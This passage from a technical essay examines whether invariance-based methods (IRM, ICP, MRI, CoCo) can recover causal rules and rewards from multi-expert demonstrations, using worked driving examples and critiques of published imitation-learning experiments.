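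The best reply is that O refers to the part of the reward that Ovinnikov and colleagues assume all experts share, not to either driver's private reward. On that reading, both roads are equally good because both lead to the airport. A driver's preference then changes only how often each road appears in the recordings. It affects the choice of action but does not change the equation for the label.

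This would settle the matter if somebody supplied the label. An examiner could watch both drivers and mark each turn as good or bad for reaching the airport, and the marks wouldn't depend on who was driving. But expert datasets contain no such marks. Every recorded step counts as expert-level, and the contrast comes from steps that the learner takes. In the adversarial version of the method, a classifier tells the two apart, and its best possible output for a given step is

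p / (p + q),

where p is how often the expert takes that step and q is how often the learner does.

In the two-driver example, a preference of 1 means that the first driver takes the motorway 73% of the time and the second takes it 27% of the time. If the learner takes each road half the time, the formula gives a best output for the motorway turn of 0.59 in the first driver's data and 0.35 in the second's. The task values both roads equally, but the label that the classifier learns from still depends on the driver's taste. The reply therefore holds only for an ideal label that nobody has recorded.

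What does the penalty do with such data? In the feature-matching version, it measures how far each expert's average features are from those that the current reward would produce. If all experts share the same dynamics and starting states, the reward produces one average for all of them. The penalty can therefore be zero for everyone only if every expert has the same average features. As λ grows, the method moves towards features on which the experts agree, such as arriving at the airport, and away from features on which they differ, such as time spent on the coast road. (A feature that never varies also passes, for an uninteresting reason.)

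That may be reasonable to learn, but what experts agree on is not the same as the goal of the task. If all the drivers trained at one school and tap the brake twice before stopping, the learned reward keeps the double tap. If two drivers both care about their passengers' comfort but one cares more, their average smoothness differs, and a heavy penalty removes comfort from the reward even though both were pursuing it. Differences in preferences work as interventions only when experts weigh the real goal equally and vary in everything else.

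In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar look at a related problem in language models, where developers learn a reward from people's choices between answers. They count differing preferences and confounding by characteristics of individual users among the obstacles to learning a reward that generalises. For expert demonstrations too, it seems better to treat a difference in taste as a problem until someone shows that it did not change the goal.

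### When the target is the action

In behaviour cloning, the label is the expert's action, and the equation that produces it is the expert's policy. Two experts with different policies therefore have different target mechanisms by definition. Two experts with the same policy can still provide useful environments, but the useful variation then comes from their roads or instruments.

The braking example shows what can happen if an analyst ignores this. The first driver follows a = x + ε, with all variances equal to 1. Another driver brakes twice as hard at the same closing speed, so a = 2x + ε, and has a gauge whose error has variance 2.5. The best prediction of a from x alone is x for the first driver and 2x for the other, so the true cause fails the invariance condition. The spurious feature passes because the best prediction from the gauge reading z alone is 0.67z for both drivers. This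 rule has the smallest total error of all linear rules with zero penalty for both drivers, and IRM selects it when λ is large, even though a car controlled by it would never brake if someone disconnected the gauge.

The match is exact because the gauge variance is 2.5, and other values would give different answers. But the rule that uses only x fails whatever the gauge is like, because the drivers respond to x differently. ICP also rejects the rule 0.67z, because its errors have variance 0.67 for one driver and 1.67 for the other. Every set of variables therefore fails, which at least tells an analyst that some assumption is wrong.

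Bica and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming a single policy, so their environments belong in the table's row on irrelevant features of the recording. In their experiments, one pre-trained program for each control task supplied the demonstrations in both training environments. For BeamRider, an Atari game, they kept the player's rule the same but rotated the picture ten degrees to the left in one environment and ten degrees to the right in the other, then tested on the upright picture.

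Besides a shared policy, however, their method needs the states that drive the action to have the same distribution in every environment. A classifier predicts the environment from the learned state, and training adjusts that state until the predictions are no better than chance. If one hospital admits sicker patients than another, severity helps the classifier identify the hospital, so training tends to remove severity from the learned state, even though doctors plainly act on it. ICP relies on interventions on the causes, but this method rules them out, so a dataset that suits one may be useless for the other.

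Experts can also appear to differ when they follow the same rule. For example, two drivers might both follow a = x + u + ε, where u is their response to brake lights two cars ahead, which they can see but the log doesn't record. On a country road, u is unrelated to x. In a city, where traffic bunches up, u averages 0.5x. In the log, the country driver then appears to follow a rule of x and the city driver a rule of 1.5x. A real preference for harder braking would produce the same averages. Bica and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that the data include everything that affects the expert's actions.

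Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, study demonstrations with such gaps. They write the recorded action as

a = π(s, u) + n,

where π is the expert's policy, u is what the expert saw and the recording lacks, and n is noise that neither the expert nor the learner can see. Their example is airline pricing. Staff set prices with knowledge of seasonal demand and events that the dataset omits, while fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know at the time, also move the recorded price. The noise n can affect both the state and the action, so it creates a spurious link between them.

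Their solution uses the earlier part of each demonstration as an instrument and doesn't compare experts. An instrument is a variable that helps predict the state but has no link to the noise in the action, so the noise at one moment must be independent of the noise k steps before. The method then looks for a policy whose errors average to zero given everything recorded up to k steps ago. The policy also uses the history to estimate u, because past prices reveal something about the season. The method learns the best guess at the expert's action from the history, not the expert's own rule, because that rule depends on information the learner never gets.

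Shao and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of the pricing problem and on three simulated robots. The robots had to follow a changing target speed that the expert knew but the data omitted. With 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, the method outperformed the alternatives they tried, while behaviour cloning on the pricing problem did little better than acting at random. The advantage shrank as k rose from 1 to 20, because older history is less informative about the present. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the value of k generally cannot be verified empirically. The approach doesn't require assumptions about how experts differ, but it does require one about how long the noise lasts.

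### What the experiments varied

The experiment closest to the theory of preferences uses a small grid on which an agent travels from the bottom left corner to the top right. Ovinnikov and colleagues created three groups of experts that prefer different paths between these corners. The groups have 40, 10 and 1 trajectories according to the text, but 400, 25 and 3 according to the figure caption. The largest group therefore makes up either 78% or 93% of the pooled trajectories.

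They judge the learned rewards by eye. Without the invariance penalty, the reward overfits the recorded paths and partly fails to guide the agent. Adding the penalty makes the reward reflect all three paths, and the result looks better at λ = 0.05 than at 0.01. They suggest that such a reward would work better with new obstacles but report no run with obstacles.

A second grid makes it less likely that the improvement comes from weighting. The method averages within each group and then adds up the groups, so a single trajectory can count as much as forty. But the second grid has five groups of 50 trajectories each, all moving horizontally towards a goal, so weighting the groups equally changes nothing. The penalised reward still increased towards the goal, a pattern that a smoothness penalty did not recover. This is modest evidence that the method can extract a shared goal when experts have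 different tastes. In both grids, though, the designers knew that the experts shared the goal exactly, because they had built them that way.

The robot experiments vary the experts' steadiness rather than their preferences. Ovinnikov and colleagues took pre-trained programs for five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, added random noise to each action with probability 0.3, and used ten demonstrations per robot. The noise doesn't change the reward for any given step, so it could be a legitimate intervention if some groups had more of it than others. But the researchers describe one noise procedure for all the demonstrations and don't state how they divided each robot's ten demonstrations into environments. If all ten have the same kind of noise, any division gives groups from one distribution, which are no more useful than two random halves of a dataset.

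To test a learned reward, they changed the physics of the simulator and trained a new policy from scratch on that reward. The results below are true returns after a change in body mass. The learning method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), extracts a reward from the classifier. The smoothness penalty, also called a Lipschitz penalty, is larger when the classifier's output changes steeply between similar inputs. It does not depend on which expert produced which step.

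| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty beats no penalty on every robot, sometimes by a very large margin. It does much better than the smoothness penalty on Ant, Walker2d and Humanoid, slightly better on HalfCheetah and slightly worse on Hopper. The scores behind many of these averages vary widely. On Ant, for example, the standard deviation is 935 with the invariance penalty and 1,583 with the smoothness penalty. Other combinations are less favourable to the invariance penalty. When the friction changed, for example, GAIL, another adversarial method, scored 4,037 on HalfCheetah with the invariance penalty and 4,796 with the smoothness penalty.

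Ovinnikov and colleagues chose λ separately for each task, from the values 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. They tried only three values for the smoothness penalty, so the invariance penalty had more chances to do well. They say the method's main limitation is that λ depends on the task. Picking the best-performing value also seems to require the true reward, which someone learning a reward from demonstrations doesn't have.

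An earlier workshop paper by Ovinnikov and Buhmann, *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, applied the penalty to imitation without a change of physics. One task was to move a point to a target in two dimensions. Each of ten demonstrations passed through a different intermediate goal, which amounts to a difference in preference. They tried four values of λ and four settings for the number of classifier updates per round, with both GAIL and AIRL, and reported a consistent positive effect.

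Their table doesn't show one. With GAIL and two updates per round, the version without the penalty averaged a return of −22,320, better than all four penalised versions, whose best was −27,169. Overall, the penalised version has the better average in 16 of 32 comparisons. The best of the four values of λ beats the version without the penalty in seven of the eight rows, but even if the penalty did nothing, the best of four runs would beat a fifth four times out of five on average, or in 6.4 of the eight rows. These results are about what we'd expect from a penalty with no effect.

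The workshop paper's robot results are stronger. With λ fixed at 50, the invariance penalty had the best average in 15 of 16 combinations of robot and learning method. The exception was GAIL on HalfCheetah with one of the two policy-training algorithms, where the invariance penalty scored 2,788 and a different gradient penalty scored 4,118. But the 2024 paper reports no significant effect from the invariance penalty during adversarial training. It finds a benefit only when a new policy trains on the finished reward. The two papers used different demonstrations and different values of λ, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the benefit evidently depends on details that neither paper isolates.

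### Why better transfer does not confirm the assumption

Ovinnikov and Buhmann say their largest gains on robot tasks validate their assumption that the data come from different environments. Those gains came with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores the learner's earlier attempts and reuses them. The researchers count the stored attempts as different environments, even if the experts don't vary.

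The formula p / (p + q) shows the problem with this. If an expert takes a step 40% of the time and the learner takes it 10%, the classifier's best output is 0.8. Once the learner improves to 40%, the best output is 0.5. The learner's progress changes the target mechanism, and adversarial training is meant to cause that change. The stored attempts are different data, but they aren't interventions that leave the target mechanism unchanged.

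The penalty also raised the average return in all eight robot comparisons with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that doesn't keep old attempts. Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe no deliberate variation among the ten demonstrations for those robots either. If the penalty helps even when nobody has set up different environments, we can learn little from its success about whether the environments differ in the right way.

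A likelier explanation is that the penalty acts as ordinary regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A calculation with one environment, where there is nothing to be invariant across, shows how. Suppose a classifier gives every expert step a score of m and every learner step a score of −m, where a score of m means a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) that the step is the expert's. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls as m grows, so ordinary training makes the classifier more and more confident. The invariance penalty works out as

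(m / (1 + eᵐ))².

The penalty is zero at m = 0 and peaks near m = 1.3. With λ at 50, training that starts from m = 0 stops near m = 0.02, where the classifier gives expert steps a probability of 50.5%. To become more confident, the classifier would have to pass the peak, where the penalty term is about 3.9, compared with a starting loss of 0.69. The scores of a real network vary from step to step, so the effect would be messier. Still, the penalty can limit a classifier's overconfidence even when the data contain only one expert. Ovinnikov and Buhmann note that overconfident classifiers are known to spoil adversarial training and that researchers usually regularise them to prevent this.

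The feature-matching version may have a similar side effect. Ovinnikov and colleagues give the gradient of its penalty as 2‖C‖²φ, where φ is the features and C is the difference between how often the expert and the current policy visit each state. A training step against this gradient shrinks all the features by the same proportion, much as weight decay, a standard regulariser, shrinks a model's weights. (If C has one entry per state, differentiating the penalty with C held fixed gives 2(C·φ)C instead, which changes features only in states that the expert and the policy visit at different rates.) The grid results include weight decay at only one strength, so they don't show whether a better-tuned version would have done as well.

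The robot table supports the same conclusion. On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty alone achieves 81% of the improvement that the invariance penalty brings over no penalty. On HalfCheetah it achieves 96%, and on Hopper slightly more than 100%. On Ant it achieves less than half, and on Humanoid it does much worse than no penalty, so the two penalties are not interchangeable. But one regulariser can easily outperform another on some tasks without having found any causes.

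In the hospital experiment by Bica and colleagues, by contrast, the environments differed in a known spurious feature. They added the IRM penalty to four imitation methods. The share of clinicians' decisions that behaviour cloning matched rose by less than one percentage point. For the other three methods, the share fell from 79.0% to 78.9%, from 79.4% to 76.6% and from 78.6% to 78.1%. On the control tasks, the penalty generally didn't improve performance and made training less stable. So the penalty helped much less in these experiments, where suitable interventions were certainly present, than it did for robots whose demonstrations may have contained none. The tasks and the learning methods differ too much for a clean comparison, but we wouldn't expect this pattern if invariance across experts were producing the robots' gains.

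Ovinnikov and colleagues could help separate the explanations by assigning the demonstrations to environments at random and training again with the same group sizes and λ. Random groups contain no systematic differences between experts, so any remaining benefit would have to come from regularisation. If the benefit disappeared, that would be good evidence that the method uses the differences between experts, but it wouldn't show that those differences leave the goal unchanged. Neither paper reports this comparison.

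## How can a solution be invariant and still be useless?

An invariance penalty measures how much the best version of a predictor would change between environments, not how accurate the predictor is. Training can therefore end in a degenerate solution, which meets the invariance condition but carries almost no information about the target or still relies on spurious features. Having too few environments can cause this. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a rule made only of spurious features can then meet the condition with a lower error than the causal rule. The failures below can happen with any number of environments.

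### The constant

A predictor that gives the same output whatever it observes is invariant everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a regression that uses no features as invariant but of weak predictive power. Always predicting zero gives an IRM penalty of exactly zero, because rescaling a prediction of zero doesn't change it.

The reward penalty of Ovinnikov and colleagues has the same blind spot. It is the squared distance between the average features in an expert's recordings and those under the current reward, so it vanishes for every expert if the features φ are the same for every trajectory. The model makes a trajectory's probability proportional to exp(ψ·φ), where ψ is the reward weights, so it now considers a crash as likely as an arrival. A planner can't do anything with such a reward either. If every step earns c, and each later step counts for γ times the one before, every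 policy that runs forever earns c/(1 − γ), so all policies are optimal. (In a task that ends on arrival, a constant reward can do active harm. A car that earns 1 for every moment on the road does best by never arriving.)

The rest of the training objective works against this collapse, because a constant describes the recordings badly. But a heavy penalty outweighs the rest of the objective if no informative feature has the same average for every expert. Suppose the motorway's reward exceeds the coast road's by t, so the model takes the motorway with probability σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). For a driver who takes it a share p of the time, the penalty is t²(p − σ(t))². If one driver takes the motorway 73% of the time, t = 1 gives no penalty. If a second driver takes it 60% of the time, only t = 0 gives no penalty for both, even though both drivers prefer the motorway.

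Even if both drivers have the same true share of 73%, with ten logged trips from each, their counts will differ about four times in five.

Arjovsky and colleagues describe a related loophole. If training divides the features by 1,000 and multiplies the weights w by 1,000, every prediction stays the same, but the penalty shrinks by a factor of a million. They closed the loophole by fixing w. Ovinnikov and colleagues also define their penalty with the weights set to 1, but their written objective optimises over the weights too. If an implementation trains the weights freely, a reward for taking the coast road could keep its full strength while its penalty falls to almost zero.

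Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, observed the collapse in neural networks. Two of their four tasks used images of overlapping waves, in which the coarse pattern had a stable relation to the label and the fine texture did not. The other two used handwritten digits coloured red or green, with colour as the spurious feature. The losses below are for one choice of training settings.

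| Task | Pooled, training | Pooled, test | IRM, training | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waves, regression | 0.16 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| waves, classification | 0.24 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| digits, first version | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| digits, second version | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A classifier that answers "50%" every time has a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and always predicting zero in the regression task gives a loss of 1.00. IRM had learned nothing beyond these constant predictions. Yet its losses were identical in training and testing, as a successful invariant predictor's should be, and it beat pooled training on all four tests, so a comparison with pooled training alone would have made it look successful. Comparing it with the best constant prediction exposes the collapse and takes very little computation.

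Accuracy is a poor substitute for this check. In the first digit task, IRM's accuracy was 73% in training and 23% in testing, even though its loss was 0.69 in both. Its outputs were presumably tiny numbers whose sign still tended to follow the colour. This matters for any machine that picks the option with the highest score. If two routes are otherwise equal, a planner takes the coast road whether its reward is higher by 0.001 or by 1,000, so an almost constant reward can still be spurious.

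### Experts who follow different rules

In the driving example, suppose the drivers differ only in how hard they brake. Each follows a = βx + ε, with β = 1 for the first driver and β = 1.5 for the second, and x, ε and η have variance 1 for both. Then no set of variables is invariant.

| Variables used | Best rule, β = 1 | Best rule, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, with error 2 | 0, with error 3.25 |
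| x | x | 1.5x |
| z | 0.67z | 0.76z |
| x and z | 0.5x + 0.5z | 0.75x + 0.5z |

With enough data, ICP rejects all four sets, which is again a useful warning. It rejects even the empty set, because the braking force has variance 2 for one driver and 3.25 for the other.

The warning can fail to appear, though. If the second driver's roads are quieter, with Var x at 0.44, the braking force has variance 2 for both drivers, so the empty set passes the invariance test. The gauge alone also passes, with a weight of 0.67. ICP then returns no variables, as it would if the two drivers were too alike, and IRM selects the gauge.

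IRM has no such alarm in the original case either. A rule px + qz has zero penalty for a driver exactly when

(q² − q)β² + (2pq − p)β + (p² + 2q² − q) = 0.

For β = 1 and β = 1.5 together, the only solutions are the zero rule and roughly 0.20x − 0.09z. The second has the lower error, so IRM selects it when λ is large. That rule explains 1.4% of the variance in the first driver's braking and 0.6% in the second's, and it brakes less when the gauge reads high. The compromise 1.25x explains 47% and 67%.

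Adding a third driver with β = 2 removes even the useless mixture, because a quadratic in β can have three roots only if all its coefficients are zero, which requires p = q = 0. Extra environments remove wrong answers if the target mechanism is stable, but otherwise they remove any invariant mixture that is left.

A moderate λ makes the rule rely more on the gauge. Pooled training gives 0.61x + 0.52z, while the minimum of the IRM loss at λ = 10 is about 0.3x + 0.65z. This happens because the best weight on z alone varies less between the drivers (0.67 and 0.76) than the best weight on x alone (1 and 1.5), so the penalty favors the gauge. If someone disconnects the gauge, the errors of the λ = 10 rule are about 1.5 and 2.4, compared with 1.2 and 1.8 for the pooled rule. Near λ = 34, the minimum jumps to a rule that explains about 3% of the variance.

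The value 34 is specific to these numbers, but when experts differ in preference, a search over λ may find only spurious or empty rules.

An analyst can detect this failure by also fitting a separate model to each expert. In the example, x alone explains 50% of the first driver's braking and 69% of the second's. If the separate models predict well and the invariant one does hardly better than a constant, the experts probably follow different rules, or at least appear to in the log.

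### A perfect fit

The IRM penalty is also zero at the opposite extreme. With squared error, the gradient inside the penalty is twice the average of

prediction × (prediction − action).

A model with enough parameters can reproduce every recorded action, including the random part ε. The second factor is then zero in every row, so the error and the penalty are zero for every driver. The causal rule has a total loss of 2 for two drivers with the same β, so the memorised solution has a lower IRM loss. Raising λ doesn't change this, because the penalty it multiplies is zero. The model may have used the gauge, the time of day or the position of each row in the file.

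Classifiers behave in nearly the same way. For the earlier classifier with scores of m and −m, the penalty peaks and then falls back toward zero as m grows. At m = 10 it is about 0.0000002.

One might hope to find a training method that fits everything and still ends up with the causal features. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some simple settings no such method exists. Their labels are 1 or −1, and each input is a long list of numbers made of three parts:

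- the label times a causal direction, which is the same in both environments
- the label times a spurious direction, multiplied by a strength θ, which is 1 in the first environment and different in the second
- random noise.

Each input contains more numbers than the data has rows. Wald and colleagues judge a linear classifier by its error at the worst θ between −1 and 1. They show that for suitable strengths of the two signals, with 99% probability, any method that separates all the training rows with a given margin has a worst-case error of at least 50%. In the same settings, a two-stage method that doesn't fit every row can bring the worst-case error below any chosen target.

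The purely causal classifier also fits all the training rows in these settings, so invariance is compatible with a perfect fit. But no method can reliably pick this classifier out from the many others that fit as well. This is because, as the proof shows, in so many dimensions only the part of the classifier that is a weighted sum of the training rows has any real effect on its predictions. To get every row right by some margin, the sum has to put enough weight on the rows from the first environment, and each of those rows adds some of the spurious direction to the classifier.

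The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and it shows that bad settings exist, not that every dataset is one. If the two environments are the same size, θ in the second must be above roughly −0.01, so the result applies when the spurious relation weakens or disappears there, but not when it clearly reverses. The theorem covers every θ only when one environment has vastly more rows than the other. In simulations by Wald and colleagues, several popular methods for removing spurious features fit the training data perfectly, so the problem isn't confined to methods that ignore environments.

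This failure is likely with expert datasets because they tend to be small and the networks large. Ovinnikov and colleagues, for example, had ten demonstrations per robot. A training error below what the expert's inconsistency allows suggests memorisation. With all variances at 1, no rule based on x and z can have an average error below 0.5, so an error near zero on the training rows means the model has memorised noise. Recomputing the penalty on held-out recordings of the same experts should also reveal memorisation, because the model can't have memorised those recordings.

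### A penalty that checks only the scale

The practical IRM penalty tests whether multiplying all predictions by one number would reduce the error. Kamath and colleagues built an example in which a predictor passes this test while its errors cancel out. In a driving version of this example, the label Y is 1 if the driver brakes and −1 if not, each half the time. X₁ is a real cue, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and it disagrees with Y 10% of the time in every environment. X₂ is a dashboard light that disagrees with Y 20% of the time in one car and 25% in another.

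For a rule w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, let A be the average of X₁Y, which is 0.8, and B the average of X₂Y, which is 0.6 in one car and 0.5 in the other. The penalty is zero when

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂AB = w₁A + w₂B.

Subtracting one car's equation from the other's gives 2w₁w₂A = w₂. If w₂ = 0, the solutions are the zero rule and the causal rule 0.8X₁. If w₂ ≠ 0, then w₁ = 1/(2A), and there are two more solutions, including 0.63X₁ + 0.33X₂. The losses below are half the mean squared error, and the dashboard light in the test car is wrong 90% of the time.

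| Rule | First car | Second car | Test car |
|---|---|---|---|
| pooled training, 0.69X₁ + 0.25X₂ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| causal, 0.8X₁ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| practical IRM, 0.63X₁ + 0.33X₂ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Practical IRM selects the wrong rule because that rule has the lower training loss, and the rule relies on the dashboard light more than the pooled rule does. Kamath and colleagues show that increasing λ moves the solution smoothly from the pooled rule to this worse one. Adding more cars doesn't help either, as long as the light is wrong less than about 28% of the time in each, because the solutions no longer depend on B.

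The first car shows the cancellation. In the common case, when both cues point to braking, the rule predicts 0.96, but the average of Y is 0.95. In the rarer case, when only the real cue points to braking, the rule predicts 0.29, but the average is 0.38. The first prediction is slightly too high and the second is too low, so no single rescaling would improve both. The rule would fail the full definition of IRM, which allows any refitting, because the averages differ between the two cars.

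The extra solutions exist only if the real cue disagrees with the label less than about 15% of the time. In the original demonstration by Arjovsky and colleagues, the cue is wrong 25% of the time, and the practical penalty gives the right answer. The 15% threshold is a problem for expert data, because a good driver's actions rarely disagree with the real cue. Ovinnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their reward penalty is also a linear version.

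This failure does not show up in the training loss or the penalty. To detect it, an analyst has to group moments with similar predictions and compare each group's average label across experts. In the example, the moments with a prediction of 0.29 have an average label of 0.38 in one car and 0.50 in the other.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural networks on coloured digits, using 100 random choices of training settings. In the counterexample, IRM and pooled training did about equally well, so IRM's theoretical disadvantage mostly didn't appear. On the original version of the digits, IRM clearly had the lower test loss. But choosing among the trained networks by their results on the training environments would have selected one notably worse than "always zero".

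A strong penalty can also fail when data are limited. In another example with three environments, the real cue was wrong 25% of the time in each, while the spurious cue was wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The strict version of the penalty found the causal rule. Kamath and colleagues then imitated sampling error by changing these percentages by at most half a percentage point, and the same method returned the zero rule. The penalised version was less sensitive to such changes at a given λ, but it too dropped abruptly to zero as λ rose. Deviations of that size are typical with several thousand independent rows per environment, and consecutive frames of a drive are far from independent.

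### An invariant feature that stops varying

Even the full definition of IRM can select a poor rule from among those that are truly invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two features, where a one-unit change in either feature predicts the same change in the target in every environment. The first feature varies by the same amount in every environment. The second varies more than the first in the training environments, so IRM selects the rule that uses it. In other environments the second feature is nearly always zero, and that rule does no better than predicting a constant.

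Drivers may respond to brake lights ahead in the same way everywhere, but an empty road has none. A policy learned from city drivers that relies only on brake lights could therefore be perfectly invariant and still have no useful information in the countryside. An analyst can look for this problem by checking how much each learned feature varies in recordings of the conditions where the machine will work. These recordings don't need to include experts driving.

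### Remedies and their limits

Huh and Baidya argue that IRM fails because it imposes a separate condition on each environment instead of comparing environments directly. Their alternative, MRI, requires the same average output wherever the label is the same, whereas IRM requires the same average label wherever the output is the same. In practice, MRI requires the average of output times label to be equal in all environments. For linear rules this condition is also linear, so the training problem has a single minimum and training can't get stuck at zero.

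In their experiments MRI never collapsed to the zero predictor. On the wave regression its test loss was 0.54 with the usual penalty and 0.46 with a more careful optimiser, which matches a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. On the first digit task, however, the corresponding losses were 0.66 and 0.64, not far below the constant predictor's 0.69. The more careful optimiser also kept IRM from collapsing to the constant on three of the four tasks, but IRM's test loss remained well above its training loss, for example 0.62 against 0.23 on the wave regression.

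MRI needs the labels and the causal features to have the same distribution in every environment, as Huh and Baidya acknowledge. In the original driving example, both drivers follow a = x + ε. If only the traffic changes, with Var x going from 1 to 4, the rule x fails MRI's condition because busier roads mean more braking. Only multiples of z − x satisfy the condition, and the best of them is 0.5z − 0.5x, which brakes less the faster the gap closes. If only the gauge's noise changes, the average of z times a stays at 2, so the condition excludes nothing and MRI gives the same answer as pooled training. MRI would work if the gauges had different scales and the drivers met the same traffic, but experts who work in different places rarely meet the same situations equally often.

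Another proposal, by Ahuja and colleagues in 2021, adds an information bottleneck to IRM to limit how much the learned features retain about the input. This can remove features when a smaller set predicts equally well. But constant features retain the least information, so the bottleneck alone can't prevent a collapse. Huh and Baidya found that this version did significantly worse than MRI on the wave classification task.

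Kamath and colleagues suggest instead a tolerance ε, under which a predictor would pass if refitting it to any one environment reduced the error there by no more than ε. They left how to do this in practice as an open problem. For the drivers with β = 1 and β = 1.5, the compromise 1.25x passes at a tolerance of 0.0625. The gauge rule 0.72z passes at only 0.009, and its errors are 0.68 and 0.77, compared with 1.06 for the compromise. Any tolerance that admits the useful compromise therefore also admits the gauge rule, and a method that then picks the most accurate rule will choose the gauge rule.

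## Can the recorded data show whether the needed interventions occurred?

All the methods and remedies above assume that the recordings contain suitable environments, meaning that the other variables differ enough between experts while the rule that produces the action stays the same. Before training, an analyst can learn a good deal from the recordings about how much the other variables differ. The recordings are weaker evidence about the rule, because a variable missing from the log can make one rule look different between experts or hide a real difference.

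### Do the recorded variables differ enough?

*Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogeneous Environments* (Yin, Wang and Blei, 2023) proposes a check that an analyst can run before looking at any actions. The check is part of CoCo (constrained causal optimisation), a method related to IRM. IRM's penalty adds up one term per variable, so errors in different variables can cancel. CoCo instead requires each variable to have either a weight of zero or a weight that no small change would improve in any environment.

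The check requires at least one variable that the analyst knows to be exogenous, meaning unrelated to the noise in the expert's action. For each environment, the analyst multiplies each exogenous variable by every recorded variable and averages each product over that environment's data, which gives one row per exogenous variable. Stacking the rows from all environments gives a matrix with one column per recorded variable. The check passes if this matrix has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

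Let β be the true weights and α the weights of some other rule. If both rules leave errors that are uncorrelated with the exogenous variables in every environment, the matrix times (α − β) must be zero. If the matrix has full column rank, α must equal β.

If the analyst in the braking example knows that closing speed x is exogenous, each environment contributes the row (E[x²], E[xz]). Since z = x + ε + η, both entries equal the variance of x. The table applies the check to the four earlier cases and to a new one in which the second car's gauge shows twice the pressure, so that z = 2a + η. The last column lists the rules that are best in both environments among rules fitted to x alone or to x and z.

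| What changes in the second environment | First row | Second row | Rank | Rules that are best in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the gauge's noise | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | x |
| only the traffic | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 1 | x and 0.5x + 0.5z |
| both | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 1 | x |
| neither | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | x and 0.5x + 0.5z |
| the gauge's scale | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 2 | x |

Only the change of scale passes. Yet the last column shows that x is the only invariant rule in two of the cases that fail, so a failed rank check doesn't prove that the environments are inadequate. (Yin and colleagues call the condition "sufficient but necessary", presumably a slip for "not necessary".)

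The last column is itself a more accurate check. Yin and colleagues call the environments effective if regressions on all sets that include the exogenous variables yield only one invariant rule. Recorded data are enough to determine this, but the number of regressions doubles with each additional variable, so they offer the rank check as a substitute that requires less computation.

Passing the check supports using CoCo, but not necessarily other methods. For example, ICP still returns nothing when only the gauge's scale changes, just as it does when only the gauge's noise changes. The check also assumes, without testing, that the exogenous variable is exogenous. The matrix needs at least as many rows as columns, so a log with twenty variables, four of them known to be exogenous, needs at least five environments.

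In practice, sampling error can raise the matrix's rank even when the data don't differ in any useful way. Two random halves of one recording might give the rows (1.01, 0.99) and (0.98, 1.00), which form a matrix of rank 2. An analyst therefore has to check whether the matrix is further from losing rank than chance would explain, for example by repeating the calculation on random splits.

Yin and colleagues use the check as a stopping rule. They collect data from new environments, updating the matrix each time, until the rank is full. But each new expert makes it more likely that the data vary enough and less likely that all the experts follow the same rule. The stopping rule tests only for variation, because Yin and colleagues assume that every new environment is a valid intervention.

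### Detecting noise that did not change

The three-environment theorem of Montagna and Locatello requires the noise of every variable to shift between environments. Their appendix gives no procedure for detecting from the data whether some noise terms stayed the same, although they write that it does. They prove there that in a broad class of models with finitely many parameters, the parameter settings that violate their variability condition have measure zero, provided at least one setting satisfies it. Violations would therefore almost never occur if every parameter were drawn at random from a continuous range. But two cars with the same model of gauge routinely violate the condition, because the gauge noise doesn't shift between them.

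For linear Gaussian models, though, a check does follow from the mathematics. In the braking example, the logarithm of the joint density is, apart from a constant, minus one half of

x²/Var x + (a − x)²/Var ε + (z − a)²/Var η.

Subtracting one environment's sum from the other's cancels the terms whose variance stayed the same. If the traffic variance rises from 1 to 4 and the gauge variance from 1 to 3, the difference is 0.75x² + 0.67(z − a)². It has two squared terms, so two of the three noise terms shifted. This number equals the rank of the difference between the two inverse covariance matrices, so an analyst can find it without knowing the causal graph.

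The result would help in choosing a method. If all three noise terms shifted, the driver's own noise was one of them, which violates ICP's assumption. If fewer than three shifted, Montagna and Locatello's condition is not met.

The calculation assumes that the coefficients are the same in both environments. Suppose two drivers' variances are all 1 and the drivers differ only in how hard they brake, with a = x + ε for one and a = 1.5x + ε for the other. The difference is then ax − 1.25x², which also has rank 2, so the count can't separate a change in the drivers' rule from a change in two noise terms. An analyst has to establish that the rule is the same before interpreting the count.

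### Is the expert's rule the same everywhere?

ICP already contains a test of this, since if it rejects every set, one of its assumptions is probably wrong. The rejection doesn't show which one. The experts may have different preferences, or one may control the pedal less steadily. A cause may be missing from the log, or the relation may be curved while the test fits straight lines.

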